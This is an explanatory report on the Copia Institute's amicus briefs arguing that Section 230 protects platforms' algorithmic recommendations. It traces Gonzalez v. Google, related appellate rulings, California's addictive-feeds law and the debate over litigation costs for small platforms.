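# The Copia Institute's amicus briefs on liability for algorithmic recommendations

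## Section 230, Gonzalez v. Google and the Copia Institute

The Copia Institute is a small American think tank that files amicus briefs (written arguments from someone who is not a party to a case) in disputes over internet law. In January 2023 it filed one supporting Google in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the first case in which the US Supreme Court agreed to interpret Section 230. That 1996 law, 47 U.S.C. § 230, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what other people post there. The case concerned recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees, often based on the user's past behaviour. The family of a woman killed by Islamic State gunmen argued that YouTube was liable for recommending the group's videos, even if it was not liable for hosting them.

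### One sentence of law

The protection at issue is a single sentence, Section 230(c)(1), and nearly every argument in the case depends on one of its phrases.

The provision begins "No provider or user of an interactive computer service". The statute defines such a service as any system that gives multiple users access to a computer server. In practice, this includes internet providers, search engines, social networks and the comment sections of news sites, which this report calls platforms. The definition also covers suppliers of software that filters, chooses or organises content.

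Under Section 230, a provider of an interactive computer service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. This protection is narrower than a general immunity for platforms. A court has to examine the plaintiff's claim, which can go ahead if it does not treat the platform as a publisher or speaker of that information.

The information must also be "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing content. A platform can itself be one. It is the provider of its own announcements, and if it helps to create a user's post, it and the user are both providers of that post and the platform has no protection for it. Lawyers for the US government, Fletcher, Granston and colleagues, cited the example of Roommates.com in *Brief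 for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur* (December 2022). The flatmate-matching site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2008 that Section 230 did not shield the site from a housing-discrimination claim over those questions, but did shield it for what subscribers wrote in an open comments box.

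Congress wrote the sentence in response to a New York trial court's decision in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (May 1995). Defamation law had long held newspapers and book publishers strictly liable for what they printed, meaning that a plaintiff did not have to prove they knew a statement was defamatory (the First Amendment has since limited this). Bookshops and libraries, which the law called distributors, were liable only if they knew or had reason to know. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated an online service as a distributor. In *Stratton Oakmont*, an unidentified user had posted statements about a securities firm on Prodigy's financial bulletin board. Prodigy had content guidelines, people to enforce them and software that screened postings for offensive language. The court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, which meant that a service would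 have been safer from liability if it had not moderated at all.

*Brief for Petitioners*, by the family's lawyers, Schnapper, Tolchin and Altman (2022), recounts the legislative history. Less than three months after the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling, the House was considering an amendment. Representative Christopher Cox, one of its sponsors, called the decision "a massive disincentive" to keeping offensive material off the internet. Representative Zoe Lofgren compared holding a service responsible for its users' posts to holding the mailman liable for the contents of a plain brown envelope. The conference report listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as a specific purpose of the section. A companion provision, Section 230(c)(2), protects good-faith removal of objectionable material.

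The courts soon applied the sentence well beyond strict liability. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that it also barred claims against a service that had been notified of a defamatory post and left it up, and other appeals courts followed. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this reading in 2020, in a statement attached to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*. He suggested that Congress might have meant only to rule out strict liability, and that the Court should take up the question in an appropriate case.

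### The lawsuit

In November 2015 three Islamic State (ISIS) gunmen fired on diners at La Belle Équipe, a Paris bistro, and killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American studying in the city. The shooting was one of several attacks there that left about 130 people dead. Her family sued Google, YouTube's owner, in 2016 under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets American victims of international terrorism claim triple damages. Later that year Congress extended the Act to anyone who aids and abets an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance, and the family's amended complaint included that claim too.

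The complaint alleged that YouTube had let ISIS post hundreds of recruitment and propaganda videos, shared advertising revenue with ISIS-affiliated accounts, and used algorithms to recommend ISIS videos to users likely to be interested in them. The recommendations appeared in a sidebar headed "Up next" and played automatically when the current video ended. Nobody alleged that YouTube favoured ISIS, whose videos were recommended in the same way as everyone else's. Schnapper and colleagues cite a YouTube executive's figure that recommendations accounted for 70% of the time people spent watching.

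The trial court dismissed the case, and in June 2021 a divided Ninth Circuit panel affirmed. The majority held that Section 230 barred all the claims except those based on revenue sharing, which failed under the Antiterrorism Act. Judge Morgan Christen's majority opinion compared YouTube's recommendations, which match content to the interests a user has shown, to a more sophisticated search engine. It also relied on the fact that the algorithm treated ISIS material like any other content.

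The panel had to follow its own circuit's 2019 decision in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, which had shielded a website from liability for emailing a user about a new post on where to buy heroin. Judge Marsha Berzon joined the majority only because of that precedent, and wrote that she would otherwise have held that "publisher" does not extend to promoting or recommending content. Judge Ronald Gould dissented on the same point. Both followed Chief Judge Robert Katzmann of the Second Circuit, who had dissented in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a similar suit over Facebook and Hamas. Two of the three judges therefore disagreed with the reading of Section 230 that decided the case. This made it a natural candidate for Supreme Court review, and Altman, Weininger and colleagues emphasized the disagreement in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (April 2022).

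### The petitioners' case

The petition argued that Section 230 protects "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to display or withdraw a post, but not recommending a post to a particular person. In October 2022 the Court agreed to hear the case. When the family's lawyers filed their full argument at the end of November, they replaced the question with a more open one about when the defence covers recommendations, and they largely dropped the editorial-functions test. They now took the three phrases of the statute in turn and argued that a recommendation could fall outside any of them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that signed a brief on Google's side, called the two theories "mutually incompatible". The criticism has some merit, because a test based on what publishers traditionally do takes "publisher" in its everyday sense. The new brief treated that sense as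 the lower courts' basic mistake, though it kept an everyday-sense argument as a fallback.

The revised case was nonetheless the better one. Schnapper and colleagues pointed out that in defamation law a publisher is anyone who communicates the offending statement to a third person, whether or not they work in publishing. Someone who slanders a neighbour within earshot of one passer-by has published the slander. *Stratton Oakmont* was a defamation case, and the statute pairs "publisher" with "speaker", both of which support reading the word in this sense. On that reading, a claim treats the platform as a publisher if the complaint is that the content of somebody's post did the harm, but not if it is about something else the platform did, such as telling a user that the post exists and inviting him to look. The heroin email in *Dyroff*, for example, was the website's own message. If the new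 post had libelled somebody, the victim could not have sued over the email, because the email did not contain the libel.

They argued that the everyday meaning supports much the same conclusion. The *New York Review of Books* recommends books, and nobody thinks it publishes them. Suppose YouTube had posted a glowing review of an ISIS video on Vimeo, a rival site. The review would not be publication of the video, and it is hard to see why that should change if ISIS later uploaded the same video to YouTube. In response to the Ninth Circuit's point about neutrality, they argued that the statute distinguishes information by its source, so information that a platform produces even-handedly is still the platform's. YouTube's recommendation of an ISIS video is still YouTube's own statement, even if it recommends Defense Department videos just as readily.

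Two further arguments were much weaker. One was that YouTube creates the web address for each video, so it supplies its own information whenever it shows a link. The other was that a computer sending a user something unrequested is not acting as a "server", which would put the platform outside the definition of an interactive computer service. The US government, which wanted the judgment set aside, rejected both arguments. It said that links are part of running any website and that a person who opens YouTube already has access to its server.

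The petitioners also conceded that a claim treats a platform as a publisher if the platform simply sends a user third-party material and that material causes the harm. This fit poorly with their own facts, because a video that starts playing by itself closely resembles this situation, and the radicalisation in the complaint came at least partly from what the videos contained. They added that losing the Section 230 defence would not make a platform liable, since a plaintiff would still have to show that the recommendation broke some law, and recommending a defamatory book was never a tort at common law.

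### The government's position

In the Justice Department's brief, Fletcher and colleagues accepted neither side's full reading of Section 230. They agreed with Google that it bars any claim that a platform failed to block or remove someone's post, even if the platform knew what the post contained. They disagreed with Justice Thomas on this point, arguing that the common law also counted distributors as a kind of publisher. They also agreed with Google that recommending a video does not make YouTube its co-creator. Congress had expressly extended the protection to providers of tools that filter and organise content, they reasoned, and could hardly have meant to withdraw it from anyone who used those tools.

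But they argued that the recommendation itself was YouTube's own conduct. When YouTube shows a user a video she did not ask for, it implicitly tells her that she will be interested in it, and that message comes from YouTube, not ISIS. A claim based on the message, or on the design of the system that generates it, therefore does not, in their view, treat YouTube as the video's publisher.

The resulting liability would have been narrow. A court would have had to analyse the recommendation as if the video were on another company's site, giving no weight to the fact that YouTube hosted it or failed to remove it. On this view, the algorithm's neutrality was irrelevant to Section 230 but could still help YouTube show that it had not knowingly assisted anyone. The government expected plaintiffs to have trouble establishing liability. In the companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it had told the Court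 that similar allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting, even with Section 230 set aside.

### The outcome

The Court had taken the two cases together. *Taamneh* arose from an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017 and concerned what the Antiterrorism Act requires, not Section 230. The Supreme Court's docket for *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., Petitioners v. Google LLC* (2022) shows that the Court heard argument on 21 February 2023 and decided the case on 18 May, the same day as *Taamneh*.

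Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court in *Taamneh* that to aid and abet, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The platforms had made their services available to the general public, ISIS had used them, and the recommendation algorithms matched ISIS videos to likely viewers just as they matched everything else. The Court found this too passive a connection to a particular attack. The law firm Proskauer quotes the Court's warning that a contrary holding would "run roughshod over the typical limits on tort liability".

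The Court relied on *Taamneh* to resolve *Gonzalez* in a few paragraphs. In an unsigned opinion, it called the allegations "materially identical" to those in *Taamneh*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Keeps Social Media Legal Shield in Google Win*. It also said the complaint appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason. The Court therefore declined to address Section 230. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Taamneh*.

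The outcome favored Google, but the Court did not adopt Google's, the family's or the government's reading of the statute. *Force* and *Dyroff* were decisions in other cases, so they still stood.

### The Institute and its stake

The Copia Institute is the think tank arm of Floor64, the small private company behind Techdirt, a news site on technology law and policy. Mike Masnick, who founded Techdirt in 1997, runs both the Institute and Floor64. He has written at length on platforms and speech. *Protocols, Not Platforms*, his 2019 paper, argues for replacing closed social networks with open systems that any service can connect to. Catherine (Cathy) Gellis, the Institute's lawyer, also writes for Techdirt and signed the *Gonzalez* brief as counsel of record.

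That filing, *Brief Amicus Curiae of M. Chris Riley* (Gellis, 2023), was one of more than forty amicus briefs to reach the Court on 19 January 2023. Many of the others came from large companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. The three parties behind this one were much smaller. Chris Riley, a technology policy researcher who once headed public policy at Mozilla, runs a server on Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independently operated servers that exchange posts. Engine Advocacy is a non-profit that represents startups. The Institute said that it both hosted other people's speech and relied on outside platforms to spread its own work. Techdirt had published more than 70,000 articles, on which readers had left nearly two million comments. All three parties told the Court that they could not do their work without Section 230. They mainly argued that choosing which post to show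 someone is part of handling other people's speech and does not create new speech.

The brief openly comes from an interested party. Gellis also stated, as the Court's rules require, that no party's lawyer had written any of it and that nobody except the three filers and their counsel had paid to prepare or submit it. This disclosure rules out payment by Google for the brief, but it does not cover Floor64's income in general.

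The Institute has also filed in related cases. *Cox v. Sony* (2026), like *Gonzalez*, concerned liability, in this case whether an internet provider must pay for its subscribers' copyright infringement. The others concerned government control of speech. The Institute opposed Florida's law restricting how social media companies moderate posts, first in the Eleventh Circuit, which ruled in 2022, and then in the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It also filed in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), on federal officials' pressure on platforms to take posts down, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), on the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States.

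## Whether recommending a post makes it the platform's own speech

In Part I of the Institute's brief, Gellis begins her answer to the *Gonzalez* family by distinguishing the "helping functions" that a platform performs for other people's speech, which Section 230 covers, from the creation of speech, which it does not. She argues that carrying and moderating both count as help because Congress wanted platforms to carry as much good material and remove as much bad material as possible. On her account, recommending an existing video does a little of both.

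### The argument from Force

Most of the supporting reasoning comes from the Second Circuit's majority opinion in *Force v. Facebook*. A website that shows users' posts must choose where and in what order to show them, which takes editorial judgment. If exercising that judgment made the platform a creator of the posts, Section 230 would never apply, because displaying any post requires such judgment.

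This argument defeats any rule that removes protection merely because a platform exercises judgment, but not a narrower rule. A court could hold that a platform tells a user something about himself when it picks a video for him in particular, but not when it lists posts by date. The statute would still protect hosting, search and chronological feeds.

Gellis next argues that using software makes no difference, because it only does in volume what a platform may do by hand. In a footnote, she notes that listing posts chronologically or alphabetically also takes an algorithm. She is right that the use of an algorithm can't by itself determine whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech. But the same footnote says people choose these tools "as suits their expressive interests", which is awkward for a brief arguing that the platform is not speaking.

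The remaining question is who created the unlawful content. In *Force*, the court applied the material contribution test, under which a platform develops someone else's content only if it contributed directly and materially to what made the content unlawful. Gellis restates this as a rule that the content provider is the party who "imbued" the content with its objectionable quality, and acknowledges that the phrase is hers, not the court's. She likes the wording because it protects specialised sites that attract contentious posts, and a post's lawfulness can depend on facts the platform cannot see. For example, a holiday rental listing may be legal in one town but illegal in the next because the owner failed to register it there.

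By the same reasoning, a terrorist's use of a platform does not make the platform a partner in his videos. She adds that platforms are badly placed to decide who is a terrorist and that governments also get it wrong, as when the United States kept Nelson Mandela on its watch lists until 2008.

The restatement favors platforms slightly more than the law does, because one post can have two providers, while "the party who imbued" it suggests there is only one.

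### A ranked post and a compulsory question

Suppose a landlord breaks housing law by posting "Flat to let, no children" on a social network, and the network's software puts the post at the top of a flat-hunter's feed. The landlord wrote the words, and they would be just as illegal at the bottom of the feed. The ranking only helped more people see them. Under the Institute's test, the landlord is therefore the only provider of the illegal content, and Section 230 protects the network.

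Suppose a lettings site requires landlords to choose one of two answers to "Do you accept children?" before it publishes their advertisements. The site wrote the question and both answers, and many of the landlords would never have stated a preference without the form. The site has helped to make the content unlawful, so it is a provider of that content alongside the landlords.

This is how Gellis reads *Roommates.com*. (In 2012, after years of litigation, the Ninth Circuit decided that the answers the site had required were not illegal after all.)

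A third case is harder. Suppose every advertisement on the site is lawful, but the software learns to hide the larger flats from people with children. No landlord has done anything wrong, and the discrimination comes entirely from the selection. If anyone "imbued" the result with its wrongfulness, it was the platform. The test therefore protects ranking when the harm is in the post, but much less clearly when the harm is in which posts the platform shows to whom.

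### The suggestion as a separate message

Gellis relies on the *Force* majority throughout and never mentions Chief Judge Katzmann's partial dissent, although two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Gonzalez* had sided with him. Katzmann thought Section 230 protected Facebook as the publisher of its users' posts, but not as the author of the messages it sent users based on statistical analyses of what it knew about them.

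The Institute's test depends on who gave the content its objectionable quality, which assumes that the content at issue is the user's post. Katzmann disputes that assumption, arguing that the plaintiffs were suing over the suggestion and that Facebook composed it.

The Fourth Circuit divided over this point in a case about the June 2015 murders at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of the victims, alleged that Facebook had designed its software to maximise engagement, and that it had shown the killer, Dylann Roof, white supremacist material and steered him towards extremist groups. She called the algorithm a defective product.

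In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), Judge Keenan wrote for a two-judge majority that Section 230 barred these claims. Under the circuit's precedents, a claim treats a platform as a publisher if it bases liability on both the platform's passing information to others and the information's improper content. The daughter could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of content over another. Keenan observed that newspaper editors also pick front-page stories to sell papers and are still publishers. The majority also held, as a separate ground for dismissal, that the complaint did not plausibly connect Roof's use of Facebook to the murders.

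Judge Allison Rushing agreed about the ranking of posts but dissented about group recommendations. She accepted that featuring a post always implies some recommendation, and that precedent protects this. But Facebook had a feature headed "Groups You Should Join", and no user wrote those words. She quoted Katzmann and would have let the negligence claims over such recommendations proceed. The complaint alleged that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups.

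The majority did not rule on her distinction, saying that the complaint never alleged that Roof had seen the words or joined a group because of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025).

Rushing's distinction is attractive because it keeps the front page protected while still treating sentences a platform wrote as the platform's own speech. Its weakness is that a platform could delete the heading, show the same groups in an unlabelled box, and have much the same effect on someone like Roof. YouTube's "Up next" label falls somewhere between the heading and the unlabelled box, because YouTube wrote the words but they convey little about the video.

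### Moody, Anderson and the charge of inconsistency

The Institute's own filings could support another objection. In December 2023 it joined Riley and Bluesky, a social network whose original funding grew out of Masnick's *Protocols, Not Platforms*, in a brief against Florida's and Texas's content moderation laws. In *Brief Amicus Curiae of Bluesky*, Gellis (2023) called those laws direct attacks on platforms' First Amendment rights because they would control how operators run their sites, regardless of what the operators wanted to express.

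The *Gonzalez* brief had already made a similar argument. Techdirt's readers can rate a comment as insightful or funny, or flag it as abusive, and software displays the comment according to their votes. Gellis described this as an editorial choice that the First Amendment protects, citing *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The brief therefore presents ranking both as help with other people's speech and as the Institute's own expression.

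In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back for fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* accepted much of the platforms' argument. She wrote that the individual posts may come from users, but "the larger offering is the platform's". Three justices regarded this part as non-binding commentary, according to *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, a law review article critical of what followed.

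Less than two months later, the Third Circuit decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's For You page showed her a video of people choking themselves. The court reasoned that, under *Moody*, a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts is expressing itself. The recommendation was therefore first-party speech, meaning TikTok's own rather than a user's, so Section 230 did not bar the mother's claims based on it. The judges noted that their holding conflicted with *Zeran*. The Supreme Court never reviewed the decision because TikTok abandoned its appeal, a choice that the law professor Eric Goldman noted with mild surprise in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*.

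Taken literally, this reasoning would apply to Techdirt. When the site's software promotes a comment that readers have voted insightful, the Institute considers that promotion its own expression. If such a comment libeled someone, the site could lose its protection for the comments it had chosen to feature.

The same charge of inconsistency reached the Supreme Court in 2026 in *Doe v. Twitter*, a case about leaving material up rather than recommending it. Two plaintiffs sued over sexual abuse videos of themselves as minors. They had reported the videos, and Twitter (now X) replied that it found no violation of its policies. It removed the videos nine days after the first report, once a federal agent had intervened. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims for not removing the videos sooner.

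Hawley, Simpson and colleagues supported the plaintiffs' petition in *Amicus Brief of Senator Josh Hawley in Support of Petitioners*. They argued that platforms claim to be editors when a state tries to regulate them and passive conduits when a victim sues. In their view, a platform that decides to keep a video after human review must choose whether it acted as an editor or a passive conduit. The Supreme Court denied the petition on 18 May, according to the docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026).

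A denial is not a ruling on the merits, and this petition was weaker because two of the plaintiffs' claims had survived and were going forward, as X's *Brief in Opposition* (Shaffer, Michel and colleagues, 2026) pointed out. One was over the design of Twitter's reporting tools, and the other was over its failure to promptly alert the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children.

### Being a publisher and being protected as one

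Section 230 does not require platforms to be passive to receive its protection, although the senator's dilemma assumes it does. X did not claim to be passive. Shaffer and colleagues described leaving a post up as something publishers do, whether or not they know what is in it.

A newspaper that prints a reader's letter expresses itself by choosing it, and the First Amendment protects that choice. Defamation law also made the newspaper liable for a libel in the letter, and nobody thought the two rules conflicted. Section 230 removes that liability for online services and leaves the First Amendment right intact. A rule that denied Section 230's protection to services that exercise editorial control would also bring back *Stratton Oakmont*, the decision Congress meant to overrule.

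The weak step in *Anderson* is the inference that the suit is about the selection because the selection is TikTok's. If the same software, for the same reasons, had shown the girl a cookery video, there would have been no death and no lawsuit. The danger was in what the video depicted, and someone else had made the video.

Her mother makes the good point that an adult might have watched the same video safely. She argues that TikTok's wrong was sending it to a ten-year-old, and that only TikTok chose the recipient. But choosing an audience is also part of publishing. A children's magazine that prints instructions for a dangerous stunt has chosen its readers, and a suit against it would still depend on the instructions. So on the wording of the statute, the Institute has the stronger argument about ranking and targeting. It is much less persuasive about words that the platform itself writes,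 and its test offers little help where the individual posts are harmless and only the pattern of posts does damage.

Masnick has put more weight on the First Amendment. In *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (Techdirt, February 2026), he addresses people who would keep Section 230 but exclude recommended content. He considers their strongest case to be a system that the company knows could cause harm, such as one that pushes vulnerable users towards self-harm to keep them watching. He replies that a recommendation is an opinion, and that the First Amendment protects opinions even when an algorithm delivers them. He concludes that removing Section 230 would only produce lawsuits that fail at greater expense.

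If a recommendation is the platform's opinion, as Masnick concedes, then it is the platform's speech, which is the Third Circuit's premise. The concession is harmless to platforms only if the First Amendment would defeat these suits without Section 230, and that is less certain than he suggests. Calling something an opinion is a strong defence in defamation, where the plaintiff has to prove a false statement of fact, although the Supreme Court refused in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) to create a separate privilege for opinion. But a claim that a company carelessly sent a dangerous video to a child does not depend on whether any statement was false.

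### California's ruling on personalised feeds

In August 2026 a federal judge in California went further and doubted that such recommendations are expression at all. The state's SB 976, enacted in 2024, bars platforms from knowingly giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Meta, TikTok and Google asked the court to block these provisions under the First Amendment, not Section 230.

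An earlier challenge by NetChoice, a trade association, had failed largely because it treated all feeds alike. Judge Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that some feeds express a platform's message while others reflect users' preferences back to them, so a court would have to examine each platform separately. *Moody* had not settled how far protection extends between these two kinds of feed.

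The companies returned with evidence about their own systems. YouTube said its feed conveys the message that users will probably find the videos interesting and enriching, and TikTok and Meta described similar messages. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Davila (2026) was unconvinced. He reasoned that the companies rely on software to predict what will keep each user engaged and do not themselves decide what is interesting. The software does not understand the content, he reasoned, and the result is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. He considered it irrelevant that employees had designed the systems and set engagement as the goal. He also rejected the companies' comparison with content moderation, which *Moody* had treated as expressive.

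In *Gonzalez*, the Justice Department had attributed to YouTube nearly the same message that YouTube claimed in California, and had used it as a reason to deny the company Section 230's protection. Davila's view of that message supports the opposite conclusion. If a personalised feed does not express a message from the platform, it is not first-party speech of the kind *Anderson* relies on, and a suit over the feed can only be about the posts in it. Platforms would then have a stronger defence against private plaintiffs but a weaker one against state legislatures.

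The Institute wants platforms to have both defences, and the newspaper example shows that they are compatible. A divided New York appeals court accepted both in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). But a platform could also lose both if one court treats its feed as the platform's own expression and another treats it as merely a reflection of its users.

Davila's reasoning is open to challenge because choosing to maximise engagement, rather than accuracy or variety, is a human decision about what a feed is for. Keenan had also treated sorting for engagement as ordinary editorial work. The ruling is preliminary, and Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, called it a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

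The companies appealed. Later in August the judge refused to suspend the provisions during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies asked the appeals court to suspend them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports the challenge on different grounds. In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, its lawyer Aaron Mackey (2026) argues that the law infringes teenagers' own right to receive other people's posts. The companies had also invoked their users' rights, without success. But this argument is safer for anyone who wants to keep Section 230 broad, because a court could accept it without deciding that the feed is the platform's speech.

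## What losing the protection would cost, and whom

Gellis argues in Part II of the *Gonzalez* brief that a lawsuit does most of its damage before a court decides who is right. Even a platform that would win has to pay its lawyers, and a small one may run out of money before the case ends. She therefore values Section 230 mainly because it helps platforms end cases early or discourages people from filing them. She predicts that if the Court weakened it, many services would stop hosting other people's posts or stop moderating them, and some would close.

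### Techdirt, Riley and the startups

Techdirt's software sorts readers' comments by their ratings, so a ruling against algorithmic sorting might apply to it. Shiva Ayyadurai, who says he invented email, sued the company in 2017 over Techdirt articles disputing his claim and over a reader's comment. The dispute ended in 2019 with the material still online. Gellis says it led to lost time, money and business opportunities, lost sleep for Masnick, and a general chilling effect on what the company published.

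The suit against Techdirt is good evidence of how litigation affects a small publisher, but weaker evidence about Section 230. Most of the suit concerned Techdirt's own articles, which the statute has never covered. The trial court also dismissed the claims within the year, largely on First Amendment grounds, so the company did not need Section 230 to win early.

Riley runs his Mastodon server alone. He could form a company or buy insurance, but both cost money, and insurers might refuse to cover him if Section 230 no longer limited the risk. He cannot check every post, and some may be in languages he does not read. Gellis expects that Riley would have to block large amounts of material or leave moderation decisions to someone else's software, perhaps Google's.

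All of that would follow from repealing Section 230, but the *Gonzalez* family wanted something narrower. According to a footnote in the brief, Mastodon offers only a few algorithmic tools, such as a display of trending posts, so a rule aimed at personalised recommendations would barely affect Riley's server. The best reply is that a plaintiff could call almost any display of posts a recommendation, and Riley would have to pay a lawyer to show that his wasn't one.

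For startups, Gellis relies on figures Engine gave to regulators. A motion to dismiss can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, and discovery (the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony before trial) costs far more. Defending one frivolous claim can cost more than the company is worth. Obeying a demand letter is much cheaper, so a startup that cannot afford a lawyer may have no real choice but to take the post down, even if it is lawful.

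### Veoh, Cox and Craigslist

Gellis says the consequences can already be seen in claims that Section 230 doesn't cover. Copyright is the main example. Platforms facing copyright claims depend on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which protects them only if they meet certain conditions. Platforms that store users' material must remove it when a copyright owner complains, and all platforms need a policy for cutting off repeat infringers.

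Universal Music sued Veoh, a small video site that competed with YouTube. The Ninth Circuit held in 2013 that the DMCA protected Veoh, but the company had gone bankrupt three years earlier. The case illustrates Gellis's point that a valid defence can succeed too late to help the defendant, although a small rival to YouTube might have failed anyway. It is weaker evidence of how long a suit over recommendations would last, because Veoh had to prove that it met the DMCA's conditions, whereas a court can sometimes reject a recommendation claim on the complaint alone, as the Supreme Court did in *Taamneh*.

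In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the Fourth Circuit denied the DMCA's protection to Cox, a broadband provider that had not cut off subscribers accused of repeated infringement. Gellis objects that no court had tested the accusations and that many were invalid. But the trial court threw out one set of claims because that plaintiff had no right to enforce the copyrights. That doesn't show that the subscribers had copied nothing. Gellis also leaves out the Fourth Circuit's main reason, which was that Cox had routinely reconnected customers after supposedly terminating them. The case illustrates how conditional protection pushes a provider to treat accusations as proven, but it can't show anything about ranking, because Cox was only supplying an internet connection.

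Craigslist is the most telling of the three. In 2018 Congress removed Section 230's protection from certain sex-trafficking claims, and Craigslist closed its personal ads that March, before the amendment became law. It gave up a section full of lawful posts because of the risk alone. But a platform worried about liability for its recommendations could keep hosting risky posts and just stop promoting them. Many critics of platforms would count that as a success. Gellis would not, because she regards promoting and demoting posts as part of moderation, and a platform afraid to rank anything would also have trouble pushing abuse down the page.

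### The copyright argument at the Supreme Court

The Institute developed the copyright argument in *Cox v. Sony*, in which record companies wanted Cox to pay for its subscribers' file-sharing. Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so Gellis argued from the First Amendment in the Institute's 2025 *Brief Amicus Curiae*.

She argued that Cox could have avoided liability only by disconnecting people accused of infringement, which would have punished them before any court had found them at fault. It would also have cut off their lawful speech and that of everyone else on the account, which might belong to a hospital or a university. She pointed out that in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) the Court had refused to let a state ban even convicted sex offenders from social media. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) it had held that officials may not suppress speech by pressuring the companies a speaker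 depends on. She warned that if the law allowed such pressure for copyright, nothing would limit it to copyright.

The Court ruled for Cox in March 2026 without relying on Gellis's constitutional theory. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve people it knows to be infringing is not enough. The ruling somewhat undercuts Gellis's fear of unlimited liability, because the usual limits on holding one party liable for another's wrong were enough to protect Cox. But Cox had to litigate for more than seven years, longer than most startups could have, and a jury returned a $1 billion verdict against it before the Court ruled.

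### How much a defence costs

In Techdirt in February 2026, Masnick estimated that a platform can end a case under Section 230 for $50,000 to $100,000, or perhaps $250,000 with appeals. Relying on the First Amendment would "probably" cost $5 million to $10 million. Google and Meta could afford that, he wrote, while smaller companies would leave the market or block content at the first legal threat. If he is right, removing protection from recommendations would entrench the large companies it was meant to restrain.

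He gives no source for either range. The lower range is consistent with Engine's figure for a motion to dismiss, but Engine signed the *Gonzalez* brief with the Institute. *Understanding Section 230 & the Impact of Litigation on Small Providers* (2022) also concludes that litigation devastates small providers and that Section 230 limits the damage by ending cases early. It is hardly independent either, since it comes from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and names Techdirt among its small entities. Huddleston (2026), in the *George Mason Law Review*, also expects smaller platforms to suffer most if algorithms lose protection.

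The direction of these estimates is plausible, but the hundredfold gap is harder to accept. Masnick compares a case that ends on a motion to dismiss with one that goes through discovery and perhaps a trial. First Amendment defences sometimes succeed on a motion to dismiss too, as Techdirt's did. The size of the typical gap depends on how often they do, which his figures do not include.

One of his examples is closer to recommendations than Veoh. Google removed a company called e-ventures from its search results because it considered the company's methods spam. A court refused to dismiss the resulting suit under Section 230, and Google won on First Amendment grounds only after spending more on lawyers. By contrast, *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* (Goldman, 2026) describes a federal court in Texas dismissing a man's claims that X had left up an anonymous post and that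 its algorithms had amplified it. The court held that Section 230 "clearly bars" the claims.

### The case for a hearing

Ending a suit early saves the defendant money partly by denying the plaintiff a hearing. If Section 230 applies, it makes no difference how careless the platform was or how badly the plaintiff was hurt, and the platform may never have to hand over its internal documents.

Earl (2025), in *Up in Smoke*, compares the platforms' position with the tobacco companies'. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a lifelong smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court reversed the award, so he never collected it, but discovery revealed what the industry had known. Another argument is that a company that pays nothing for the harm its design causes has less reason to spend money on a safer one. The plaintiffs' side can also say that hopeless claims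 will fail anyway, because a plaintiff still has to prove that the company breached a duty and that the breach caused the injury.

Masnick calls the tobacco comparison absurd because cigarettes physically destroy the lungs, whereas the First Amendment protects speech. This is a fair answer to someone who blames a video for changing a viewer's mind, but a less complete one to the claim that the product keeps children using it compulsively, whatever they watch.

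Juries have now accepted claims of this kind. According to the JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, New Mexico won a jury verdict against Meta in 2026. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a suit by a young woman who said the platforms had harmed her mental health as a child. Her case was a bellwether, or test case, for many similar suits.

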